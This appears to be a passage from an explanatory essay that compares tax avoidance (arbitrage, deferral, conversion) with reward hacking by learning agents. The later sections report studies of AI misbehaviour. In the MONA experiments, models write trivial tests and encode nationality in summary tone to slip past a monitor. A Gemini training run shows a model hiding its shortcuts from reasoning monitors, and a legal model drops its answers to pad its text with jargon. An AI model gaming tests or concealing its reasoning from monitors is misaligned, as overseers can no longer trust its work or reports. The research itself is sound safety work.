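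Suppose a machine that costs 90 to replace pays 110 because the firm that owns it holds an exclusive licence, and the machine and licence together are worth 100. If the firm deducts 100, it pays tax of 4 at a 40 percent rate and the value stays at 100. If it deducts only the replacement cost of 90, it pays 8, keeps 102, and the value drops to about 96.2. The value then depends on the owner's tax rate, but buying the machine is still worthwhile because 96.2 is more than 90. Bond and Devereux likewise find a class of business taxes that do not change investment decisions under either meaning, although the replacement-cost version raises substantially more revenue.

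### Portfolios with borrowing

Samuelson's theorem covers the value of one asset at a time, but hackability depends on how plans are ranked, and a plan can combine many assets and loans. Neither Samuelson nor Skalse and colleagues connect the two. The result below is an inference from the linearity argument in the previous section.

Suppose a taxpayer can borrow at 10 percent and use only borrowed money to buy any amount of several assets at fixed prices. The pre-tax value of a plan is what is left at the end of the year after repaying the loan. Each 100 invested is then worth 2 if the asset returns 12 percent, 1 if it returns 11 percent, and −1 if it returns 9 percent. The plan's value is a weighted sum of the amounts invested. If the tax rate is flat and losses reduce tax at the same rate that gains increase it, the after-tax value is also a weighted sum of those amounts, with different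 weights.

This is the situation of an agent with two rewards, with amounts invested in place of visit counts. If the taxpayer can adjust every amount slightly up or down, and neither value is zero for every plan, no reversal remains only if

K = cV

where V is the plan's value before tax, K its value after tax, and c a positive number that is the same for every asset. The converse is immediate, since multiplying every value by the same positive number changes no rankings.

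A tax that keeps single assets in the right order can still create reversals, as it could for the investor with a fixed sum to divide, and borrowing makes the condition for avoiding them stricter. The 50 percent tax on returns above 4 percent created no reversals for that investor, but it does once he can borrow at 10 percent and deduct all the interest. An asset that returns 9 percent leaves 6.5 percent after tax, and the loan costs only 5 percent after the deduction. Borrowing to buy the asset therefore loses 1 percent before tax and gains 1.5 percent after it. Knetsch's deal has the same structure.

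A comprehensive income tax at a flat rate of 40 percent avoids reversals because it taxes each asset's full return and deducts the full interest, so the taxpayer keeps 60 percent of the profit on every plan. A rate of 100 percent also avoids reversals, but only because it makes every plan worth nothing after tax, as a trivial reward would.

### A narrower base that also passes

A comprehensive base therefore rules out reversals among these plans, though at least one other base also leaves nothing to exploit.

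A cash-flow tax lets a business deduct the whole cost of an asset when it buys it, and then taxes everything the asset brings in. In its simplest form it ignores interest, so borrowers can't deduct the interest they pay and lenders owe no tax on the interest they receive. The one-year machine costs 100, and the immediate write-off saves 40 of tax, so the buyer puts in only 60. At the end of the year the machine brings in 110, and the buyer pays 44 in tax and keeps 66. The return is 10 percent on 60, the same rate as without the tax.

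Benge and Fane credit this result to Brown (1948) and explain it by treating the government as a shareholder. The government pays 40 percent of the costs and takes 40 percent of the receipts, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing for the investor who holds the remaining 60 percent. In the borrowing example, the buyer borrows 60 percent of the price, owes interest on that, and keeps 60 percent of the receipts. The buyer's profit on every asset is 60 percent of the pre-tax profit, as it is under the comprehensive tax at the same rate.

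Yet the cash-flow base is much narrower. Someone who puts 100 of their own savings into the machine pays 4 of tax on the return under the comprehensive tax, but nothing in present value under the cash-flow tax. The government gets 44 at the end of the year, but it gave up 40 at the start, which would have grown to 44. In present value, it collects revenue only from projects that earn more than the interest rate.

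The step from Chorvat's argument to the general claim fails here. A cash-flow tax omits a large part of comprehensive income, but it omits the same part for every asset, so it draws none of the baseless distinctions the argument relies on. Reversals depend on whether the law treats assets and loans alike, and a tax base can do that without including all income.

The cash-flow tax has its own weakness, because its rate has to stay constant. *Optimal Capital Income Taxation* (Abel, 2007) derives a return on capital that depends on the ratio of what owners keep next year to what they keep this year. If the rate is about to fall from 40 to 20 percent, a buyer of the one-year machine pays 60 after the write-off and keeps 88 at the end, a return of nearly 47 percent. Even a machine that loses money before tax could easily look attractive. *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation* (Howitt and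 Sinn, 1989) finds that when people see a tax change coming, a tax of this kind can distort more than an income tax does.

An incomplete tax base can also allow arbitrage even when it does not distort investment decisions. Benge and Fane consider a tax that omits gains on unimproved land but lets owners deduct the true depreciation of their buildings. If installing buildings involves no adjustment costs, the omission does not cause overbuilding. The supply of land is fixed, so a tax break cannot produce more of it. But if land rises in value by 10 percent a year and interest at 10 percent is deductible at a 40 percent tax rate, an investor can borrow 100 to buy land, gain 10 untaxed and pay 6 in interest after the deduction. Buyers competing for that profit will bid up the price of land, but until they do, the profit is available.

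### Two sound rules that fail together

The comprehensive tax allows deductions for true depreciation and interest, while the simple cash-flow tax allows an immediate deduction for the whole cost but none for interest. If a legislature allows both the immediate deduction and the interest deduction, the tax rewards borrowing for its own sake.

At a 40 percent tax rate, the buyer of the one-year machine writes off the 100 it costs, saves 40 in tax and borrows the other 60. At the end of the year the machine returns 110, of which 44 goes to tax, and the remaining 66 exactly repays the loan with its 6 of interest. If the buyer can also deduct the interest, that saves another 2.4 in tax. The buyer then earns 2.4 without putting in any money, from a machine that makes no profit before tax.

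The table gives the year-end profit on this machine under each pair of rules, for a buyer who borrows whatever the write-off does not cover.

| | Interest deductible | Interest not deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct true fall in value | 0 | −4 |
| Deduct full cost at once | 2.4 | 0 |

The zeros are the two neutral taxes. They match Abel's rules for a single firm, which are immediate write-off if the firm cannot deduct its financing costs and true depreciation if it can. The −4 is also a distortion, but in the other direction. Under that pair of rules, a machine that pays 112 makes a profit of 2 before tax but a loss of 2.8 after tax, so the buyer turns down a good investment.

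Knetsch mixed the two systems in the same way. He deducted his interest, as an income tax allows, while his savings grew untaxed until he withdrew them, as they would under a consumption tax. He would have lost money under either system applied consistently.

Such mixtures are common in tax law. The Cato Institute (2023), a think tank that wants the United States to move toward a consumption base, describes the federal income tax as a hybrid, part Haig-Simons and part consumption. Cato has a stake in the debate, but its description fits a tax that applies to interest as it arises and to many other gains only on sale.

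Tax rules can remove the mismatch without giving up the write-off. *Interest Ceiling Must Be Adjusted Basis Times Interest Rate* (Johnson 2022) argues for capping the interest deduction at an asset's adjusted basis times the interest rate. Adjusted basis is the part of the asset's cost that the owner has not yet deducted. After an immediate write-off it is zero, so the cap allows no interest deduction and the 2.4 disappears. If the owner instead deducts the true fall in value, the basis starts at 100 and the cap allows the full 10 of interest. Either way, the taxpayer ends up in one of the two zero cells. A cash-flow tax can keep both the write-off and the interest deduction if it taxes the loan as a receipt and makes the repayment deductible. The extra deductions at the end of the year then only pay back, with interest, the tax on the loan at the start.

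The profit also depends on having other income. A firm with no other income can't use the 100 write-off immediately, so it must carry the loss forward to the end of the year. Its deductions of 100 for the machine and 10 for interest then cancel its 110 of receipts, so it owes no tax and makes no profit. Sinn (1987) makes the general point that deductions for interest and for accelerated depreciation compete with each other where the law limits the use of losses.

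### Arbitrage that costs nothing

The 2.4 comes entirely from tax arbitrage. Like the gold scheme without its fee, the plan doesn't change pre-tax value, so it isn't hacking under the strict definition unless it costs something.

That is an odd way to sort schemes, because it misses the most lucrative one and catches a similar but more expensive one. It becomes absurd in a textbook market where every asset returns exactly the rate of interest. Every debt-financed plan there is worth zero before tax, so no tax could create a strict reversal among them, even if it let people extract unlimited money from the government. In reward terms, the true reward would be trivial. The portfolio result matters only because real assets differ in value and real transactions have costs.

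Even Knetsch's reversal depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The insurance company gained what he lost before tax. Weisbach observes that the deal consumed no real resources except those used to plan it. The two parties' combined pre-tax loss was therefore far smaller than $91,570, though the same tax revenue was at stake.

Tax law has its own version of the test. According to Weisbach, U.S. taxpayers must expect a profit before tax to qualify for a deal's tax benefits. This rule compares the deal's pre-tax value with that of doing nothing, which is half of the test for a reversal. It would also catch costless arbitrage if it required a profit strictly above zero. But a threshold of zero is too lenient when a deal ties up capital, since a tiny profit passes even if lending the money would have earned more. It can also be too harsh. People accept a low yield on city bonds because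 the interest is tax-exempt, so borrowing to buy them shows a pre-tax loss, even though the low yield is how the subsidy reaches the city.

The test may also push people toward worse behaviour. Weisbach suggests that if Knetsch had been smarter, he would have taken on some real risk to give the deal a better chance in court. That would have put risk in the wrong place and done more economic harm than the deal he actually made.

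### Comprehensive income as a contested goal

Two tax bases pass the reversal test, so the test can't be used to choose between them. They differ in how they treat people's savings, and which treatment is better depends on what a tax is for.

Someone who needs a return of at least 8 percent to wait a year before spending will save when the interest rate is 10 percent. Under a 40 percent comprehensive income tax they keep only 6 percent, so they spend now. The comprehensive tax therefore also produces reversals once plans include when to spend, unlike a cash-flow tax at a constant rate. Abel similarly finds that immediate write-off, unlike true depreciation, remains neutral when prices and interest rates respond to the tax.

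Shaviro recounts that the economist Irving Fisher, writing before Simons, objected to income taxes because they discourage saving. Simons replied that people save to spend later but also for the power, security and prestige that wealth brings, and he wanted the tax to restrain inequality in those other benefits. On that view, the effect on savers is acceptable. Shaviro finds no settled answer in the literature on how much these other benefits of wealth should count.

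Even people who prefer an income tax disagree about how to define income. In 1967 the tax scholar Boris Bittker attacked the comprehensive base in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Shaviro divides the attack into three claims. First, a comprehensive base is often undesirable. Simons would have taxed people on gifts they receive, but most of his followers were content to leave gifts out. Second, it is often ambiguous, since the ideal structure "cannot be discovered, but must be constructed" through many debatable judgments. Third, its supporters made exceptions when it suited them. The economist Richard Musgrave, for example, defended the Haig-Simons definition but also favoured a deduction for high medical costs, which are hard to tell apart from consumption under that definition. Musgrave and others replied at once, and for years most tax experts sided with them, but Shaviro judges that Bittker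 eventually prevailed.

Simons had admitted one of the ambiguities. He took up an old puzzle about two officers on the same pay. One serves with the troops, while the other attends a prince, lives in the palace and goes to the opera every week. The puzzle is which officer has the higher income if the second detests opera. Simons called the problem "clearly hopeless" and set it aside because he thought such cases were rare. Brooks argues in *The Definitions of Income* (2017) that no concept of income is or can be truly comprehensive.

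None of this refutes Samuelson's theorem, which concerns assets with known cash payments. Whether the opera counts as pay doesn't affect how the theorem applies to a machine. The portfolio result doesn't depend on comprehensive income either, because its standard is the plan's value before tax. Bittker's objections apply to the further inference that the law should aim for this base because it leaves no reversals among investments. Reward designers face the same difficulty whenever they speak of the true reward as if it were already written down.

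*Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) raises a more practical objection. Weisbach favours a broader base, but thinks the Haig-Simons definition is little help to an official who has to work with the existing one. The law taxes owners who sell an asset but not owners who hold one, and an official may have to decide how to treat an owner who keeps an asset but hedges away most of the risk. The definition would tax all three owners alike, so it offers no reason to group the hedged owner with the seller rather than the holder.

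Weisbach instead proposes drawing the line where it causes the least waste. Until the late 1990s, U.S. regulations used four features, such as centralized management and unlimited life, to decide whether a business should pay the corporate tax. Firms could change these features at will, so they paid lawyers to restructure them, and the government collected no corporate tax from them. The new rule depended mainly on whether the public could trade shares in the business, which is much harder for a large firm to give up. The new rule was no closer to Haig-Simons income, under which there would be no separate corporate tax, but it gave fewer firms a reason to reorganize.

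## Deferral: the hedged share and the late penalty

An owner who keeps an asset but hedges away its risk can also avoid the tax on its gain. This is the first of four methods Stiglitz gives for escaping tax on capital income in a perfect capital market. It relied on the realization rule and on another rule in U.S. law in the mid-1980s, which reset an asset's basis, the cost used to measure a gain, to the current market value when the owner died.

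Suppose an investor wants to cash in a share that cost 100 and is now worth 200. At a 20 percent rate, selling it would mean paying a tax of 20 on the gain. Instead, the investor keeps the share and sells short its twin, a security whose price always moves in step with it. Selling short means borrowing a security, selling it now, and buying it back later to return it to the lender. The short sale brings in 200 in cash. If both prices then rise to 250, the share is worth 250, which is what it costs to buy back the twin. If both fall to 150, the share's value again matches that cost. The investor has 200 in cash and no risk, just as after a sale, but has realized no gain and owes no tax.

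If the investor dies when both prices are at 250, the heirs' basis in the share is also 250. They sell the share with no taxable gain and use the money to buy back the twin, so nobody ever pays the tax of 20.

Stiglitz points out that the usual advice, simply to hold a share until death, ignores the unwanted risk of holding it. Holding can also mean passing up better investments. Suppose the investor will die in a year, the share will earn 7 percent, and another investment would earn 8 percent. Before tax, switching leaves 216 and holding leaves 214. After tax, switching leaves only 180 to invest, which grows to 194.40, while holding still leaves 214, so the tax reverses the ranking of the two choices. The hedged version, like the gold scheme, produces a reversal only if it has a cost, such as a fee for the short sale.

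The investor can do better still by starting with no share, then buying one while selling its twin short. By the end of the year, one side of the pair has lost money and the other has gained. The investor closes out the losing side, deducts the loss from other income, and takes a matching position in another twin to stay hedged, leaving the gain unrealized until the reset at death. Stiglitz acknowledges that the law limits deductions for losses and restricts wash sales, in which an owner sells a security for the tax loss and then buys it back. But he argues that these rules would not constrain investors much in a perfect market, where there is always another security with the same pattern of returns.

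### The value of delay

Without the reset at death, the investor would only be postponing the tax. At 5 percent interest, 7.54 set aside today grows to 20 in 20 years, so a 20-year delay saves the investor 12.46 in today's money. The reset saves the other 7.54. These figures assume the investor keeps all the interest. If a 40 percent tax on interest leaves 3 percent, the investor must set aside 11.07 today to cover the same future tax, and the delay is worth less.

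The government may lose less from the delay than the taxpayer gains. Stiglitz notes that the real interest rate on U.S. government securities averaged less than 0.75 percent from 1950 to 1984. At that rate, deferring an inflation-indexed tax of 20 for 20 years costs the government less than 3 in present value. Taxpayers usually face higher interest rates, so the government is in effect lending to them cheaply. Stiglitz suggests that this could even make the capital market more efficient, because private lenders ration credit.

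He also finds that many apparent gains from delay actually come from differences in tax rates. In one of his examples, the buyer and seller of an asset put off the official sale for a year, and the buyer invests the purchase price in the meantime. To put numbers into his formula, suppose the asset cost 100 and sells for 200, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The seller pays 50 percent tax on interest and 20 percent on gains, and the buyer pays no tax. If the sale happens today, the seller pays 20 in tax, invests the remaining 180 at 5 percent after tax, and has 189 in a year. If they wait, the buyer turns the 200 into 220 and hands it over, and the seller pays the tax of 20 and keeps 200.

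Waiting gains 11, but only 2 of that is interest on the delayed tax. The other 9 comes from investing the 180 at the buyer's tax rate instead of the seller's. Stiglitz concludes that much of the gain from tax avoidance in the United States at the time came from differences in tax rates rather than from postponement.

### Executives who change the timing of their pay

Company executives can defer tax by taking stock options (rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price) instead of salary. Gorry, Hassett and colleagues (2015), in *The Response of Deferred Executive Compensation to Changes in Tax Rates*, give four reasons why this can benefit them. Executives can wait for a year when the law sets lower rates, or for a year when they earn less and fall into a lower bracket. The return on deferred pay may count as a capital gain, which is taxed at a lower rate. The whole amount can also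 earn a return before it is taxed.

Only the last of these would remain if tax rates never differed. At a 40 percent rate, an executive who takes 100 in cash keeps 60, invests it at 10 percent, pays 2.40 in tax on the interest, and ends the year with 63.60. If the employer instead invests the 100 and pays out 110 a year later, the executive keeps 66, because the delay removes the tax on the interest. This comparison ignores the employer's own tax.

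Gorry and colleagues found that deferral was worth only 3 to 4 percent when the employer could deduct all the executive's pay, but more than 50 percent when it could not deduct cash pay. Since 1993, a U.S. rule had stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of an executive's pay unless the pay depended on performance, and options counted as performance pay. Executives took nearly half of their pay above $1 million in options. This supports Stiglitz's view, because the large gain comes from the deduction rule rather than from deferral itself.

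The effect of personal tax rates was less clear. When rates rose, options made up a larger share of pay and restricted stock grants a smaller share. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the effect on total deferred pay was not statistically significant.

Gorry, Hubbard and Mathur used the same 1992–2005 data in a later paper, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income in the Presence of Intertemporal Income Shifting* (2018), to separate changes in the timing of pay from changes in how much executives earned. They estimate that taxable income rises by 2.24 percent when the share of income that executives keep after tax rises by 1 percent. Shifts between current and deferred pay account for 1.93 percentage points of this rise, and real changes in earnings for 0.31.

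The shifting estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level and falls to 1.46 with additional controls, while the real response is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample consists mostly of the five best-paid executives at each company, who have unusual freedom to choose the form of their pay. Still, the split between shifting and real response matters for judging the harm a tax does, because the Treasury can tax deferred income later. In one of the paper's calculations, allowing for deferral roughly halves the estimated welfare loss from a tax increase.

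Ordinary salaries can also move between years. When Denmark cut its top tax rate on earnings from 63 percent in 2009 to 56 percent in 2010, the best-paid 1 percent of workers shifted about 30 percent of an average month's pay into 2010 (Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov, cited in Gorry and colleagues).

### Learning agents that alternate high and low incomes

Reinforcement learning agents have also learned to lower their taxes through timing. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. The agents learn to maximize a measure that rises with their after-tax income and falls with their labor. Another learning system, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the government divides the revenue equally among the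 agents.

High earners learned to move work, and therefore income, from one year to another. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), describes them as alternating between high and low incomes, and shows the pattern for the most skilled agent in one run. By alternating, high earners paid less tax than if they had earned the same average amount every year.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this "intertemporal tax avoidance", but the gain came from differences in rates, not from deferral. The agents did it under schedules with lower rates on some high incomes. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins in a year and 20 percent above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, the first agent pays 40 and the second pays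 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues did not see the behavior under a schedule modelled on the U.S. federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

Agents in the simulation also had little to gain from delay itself. In the 2020 version, an agent's final wealth is the sum of its after-tax incomes, with no interest, so a coin of tax reduces that wealth by the same amount whether the agent pays it early or late.

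### Late penalties and time limits

In reinforcement learning, the closest match to a postponed tax is a penalty that comes long after the action that caused it. The research on reward design discussed here does not mention taxes, so the comparison is an inference.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away keeps about 13 percent of its weight. Suppose an action earns a reward of 20 now and causes a penalty of 100 in 200 steps. The discounted penalty is about 13.4, which leaves the action with a value of 6.6, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. A designer who cares equally about every step would value it at −80. A designer who discounts later harm at the same rate as the agent would also prefer the action.

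A taxpayer gains from delaying tax because the money can earn interest in the meantime. An agent that delays a penalty earns no such return, but the penalty counts for less in its score.

Developers often train agents in episodes of fixed length, and harm that occurs after the last step does not affect the return. This is like the reset of an asset's tax basis at death, which removes a tax that the owner had until then only postponed.

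*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to a second state and earn 1. The second state has no exit, and the agent loses 1 for each further step there. If the agent can see how much time is left, its best plan is to jump on the last step, so that it collects the reward and the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that can't see the time left does best to stay where it is.

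In that exercise the late jump is the right answer, because the task ends at the time limit. It becomes an exploit if the designer cares what happens after the limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". The dive gained distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

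Time limits can also encourage risk-taking. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time but has a 10 percent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. A crash carries no separate penalty, so the agent loses only its remaining chance of reaching the exit. When little time is left, that chance may be small, so the agent has less reason to avoid a crash.

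For tasks that continue after the time limit, Pardo and colleagues add an estimate of the future return from the agent's state when the episode stops. In the trap example, with a discount factor of 0.99, being in the trap is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Jumping on the last step now scores 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so the agent stays put. With this correction, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. A comparable rule for the hedged share would tax the gain at the owner's death, as if the share had been sold.

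### Long horizons and the MONA experiments

Giving more weight to the future makes late penalties count, but it also rewards agents for setting up exploits in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied exploits that need at least two steps. Its method, from Google DeepMind, is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, based on how useful they expect the action to be later. The overseer may look as far ahead as they like, but must not base the approval on what happened after the action. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to prepare an exploit whose benefit the overseer doesn't foresee.

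In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to make the tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its training score was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

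In the second experiment, the model summarized invented loan applications and then decided whether to accept each one using only its summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

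The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that score while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, then used the summary's tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on it.

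The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both, earning two rewards instead of one. The researchers varied the training horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. Longer horizons made this exploit more common, while horizons that were too short could leave the agent unable to do the task, especially when the overseer's judgments were noisy.

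Using the data released with the experiment, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 percent. Under MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. In another test by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA retrained an agent that had started out always using the exploit, which suggests that the method removes the incentive to use the exploit and does not just keep the agent from discovering it.

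A short horizon alone would not solve the problem of late penalties. In the trap example, an agent that considers only its immediate reward jumps on the first step and is penalized for the rest of the episode. The overseer's approval has to account for that future penalty. If the overseer rates the jump at −99, the jump's total score is −98 and the agent stays in the safe state. If the overseer doesn't recognize the trap, MONA provides no protection.

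How the overseer forms a judgment also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. This approval again rewarded the agent for actual outcomes, so the agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the exploit returned.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with trained classifiers that estimate whether an action will lead to the intended behavior or to the exploit. The best version showed no exploitation, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of exploits weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

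MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer to each test. It can also reduce performance, because an agent gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended trying better monitoring before MONA.

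### Who chooses the horizon

A designer can choose an agent's discount factor and the length of its training horizon, but a government cannot choose how taxpayers value the future. A tax of 20 due in 20 years costs the equivalent of about 2 today for someone who borrows at 12 percent, and about 11 for someone who earns 3 percent after tax. The government can change when the tax is due or charge interest on the delay, but it has to set those rules for people with very different finances and life expectancies.

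The designer's choice of discount factor still involves a trade-off. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 means a penalty 200 steps away keeps 82 percent of its weight instead of 13 percent. But it also gives more weight to later benefits, including those from exploits the agent must prepare in advance. An agent that plans with a world model would also need a far more accurate model. With no discounting, the return on a task that never ends can be infinite.

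With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is 200 steps away still counts for 134, enough to justify a setup that sacrifices some immediate reward. A fixed cutoff of ten steps removes the distant reward's direct influence on the action. Farquhar and colleagues warn, however, that a shorter cutoff does not guarantee safer behavior, because the first part of an exploit may earn reward by itself and leave the agent close enough to finish it.

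The designer also controls only the training horizon, not everything the trained system may pursue. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step exploits, but a model might still carry them out because of a "character" that its developers instilled in some other way.

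## Conversion: relabelled income and relabelled behaviour

An investor who hedges a share and takes the cash has, in economic terms, sold it, but still holds it for tax purposes, and that classification delays the tax. Conversion, the third of Stiglitz's principles, works through classification alone, by giving the same substance a form that the law treats better.

Weisbach argues that disputes from very different parts of tax law share one structure. Each concerns transactions that fall between two clear cases. For sales of stock, the clear cases are selling shares outright to a stranger and holding them while doing nothing else. For debt and equity, they are a senior loan that pays current interest and falls due fairly soon, and voting common stock. The transactions in between form a continuous range, and the law has to draw a line somewhere across it. Wherever the line is, the transactions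 just on either side are close substitutes, so taxpayers move to the side that is taxed less.

Moving the line does not change this. In 1997 Congress began to treat shareholders who sell short stock they already own as having sold it. Weisbach doubts that the change achieved much, because similar transactions still fall on both sides of the new line and taxpayers can probably avoid it just as easily. For example, an investor who keeps a small part of the risk may still count as a holder.

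Taxpayers also cross this line in the other direction. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that exchanging one portfolio for another that is economically identical but legally different counts as a sale. An owner whose loans have fallen in value can therefore swap them for equivalent loans and claim the loss. The regulations that deal with this decision for a single type of transaction run to almost fifty pages.

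Knowing the purpose of a rule doesn't always help in deciding which cases it should cover. The usual reasons for taxing gains only on sale are that some assets are hard to value and that some owners lack the cash to pay. Neither reason applies to publicly traded shares, yet the rule covers them too. Weisbach concludes that officials can't use these reasons to decide which dealings in such shares should count as sales.

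### Corporations by choice

The old U.S. test for corporate status shows how easy conversion can be. Corporate profits are taxed twice, first to the company and then to its shareholders, while a partnership's profits are taxed only once. With a 35 percent corporate tax and a 20 percent tax on dividends, shareholders keep $52 of every $100 in profit, while partners taxed at 40 percent keep $60.

The test counted how many of four corporate features a firm had. One was continuity of life, which a firm had unless the death, bankruptcy or departure of a member would dissolve it. So a firm could adopt a rule that such an event dissolved it, and its members could agree not to let the dissolution happen. The business could then continue indefinitely and still lack continuity of life for tax purposes.

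The most important vehicle for this was the limited liability company, which protects all its members from the firm's debts, as a corporation protects its shareholders. In 1988 the tax authority ruled that a Wyoming limited liability company was a partnership. By 1997 congressional staff had described the four-factor test as "effectively elective".

The lawyers' fees make this a strict reversal. If restructuring costs 1, which the owners can deduct, the partnership earns 99 before tax and its owners keep 59.40 after tax, whereas the corporation would have earned 100 and its owners would have kept 52.

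Under the replacement, the check-the-box rule, a firm that has no publicly traded shares and isn't incorporated under state law counts as a partnership unless it chooses otherwise. Weisbach points out that public trading and incorporation were already the real dividing lines, because a firm that needed either one for business reasons usually couldn't escape the corporate tax. He expected the change to lose some revenue, but thought a better tax could easily make up the loss.

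Companies soon found conversions under the new rule too. They used hybrid entities, which foreign law treated as corporations and U.S. law as partnerships, to avoid rules that taxed certain foreign income immediately. The Treasury acted against this practice in 1998, and Weisbach reports signs that the new rule was losing more revenue than expected.

Companies have also relabelled shares as debt, because they can deduct the interest they pay but not their dividends. Financial advisers designed a security called monthly income preferred stock, which was debt for tax purposes and preferred stock for nearly every other purpose. It effectively replaced ordinary preferred stock.

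### Gold and the holding period

The gold scheme described earlier, which gave an investor no profit before tax but a gain of 30 after tax, converts one kind of return into another. Stiglitz reasons that the price of an exhaustible resource like gold should rise at the rate of interest. The interest the investor pays and the gain on the gold are then the same return in two legal forms, taxed at different rates.

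Stiglitz shows that any asset can replace gold if it is certain to yield some positive return and the investor can sell the remaining risk through an option. A lender has little reason to refuse, since the asset serves as collateral. Even if the two tax rates were equal, the investor would still gain by deducting the interest before paying tax on the gain, much as a buyer gains from combining an immediate write-off with an interest deduction.

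Another of Stiglitz's methods uses the distinction between short-term and long-term capital gains, which depends only on a date. Gains qualified as long-term, and were taxed at two-fifths of the full rate, only if the owner had held the asset for a minimum period. An investor again buys a security and sells its twin short. Suppose each price moves by 100. Just before the minimum period ends, the investor closes the losing side and has a short-term loss. Just after it ends, the investor closes the winning side and has a long-term gain.

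At a 50 percent rate, the loss saves 50 and the gain costs 20, so the investor comes out 30 ahead on two positions that cancel out before tax. In general, the saving is 0.6 times the tax rate times the price change. Rules that set long-term gains against short-term losses hindered this, but Stiglitz argues that investors could avoid them by using options to turn other income into short-term gains.

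### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

An AI system can also change the feature its score depends on and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

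Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

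In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

The penalty applied only to shortcuts accompanied by certain words, so the same shortcut scored better without them. A developer who counted shortcuts by searching for those words would have concluded that they had fallen by more than half, when they had probably increased.

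A rough calculation suggests that much of the change was in wording. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it kept quiet about would have risen from 11 to 46. Openly mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about a tenth, while the telltale terms fell by 61 percent. The model may have used fewer or milder words for many of the shortcuts it still disclosed.

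This is conversion, but not a pure case, because the shortcuts themselves also seem to have increased. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward for the appearance of legal expertise. The reward was based on the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. For each feature, the model earned points according to how far its answer exceeded the original model's average, up to a cap. Citations had a weight of 1, jargon 0.7 and length 0.3.

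The researchers then tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 legal tasks. Any response that didn't end with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" counted as wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
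| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

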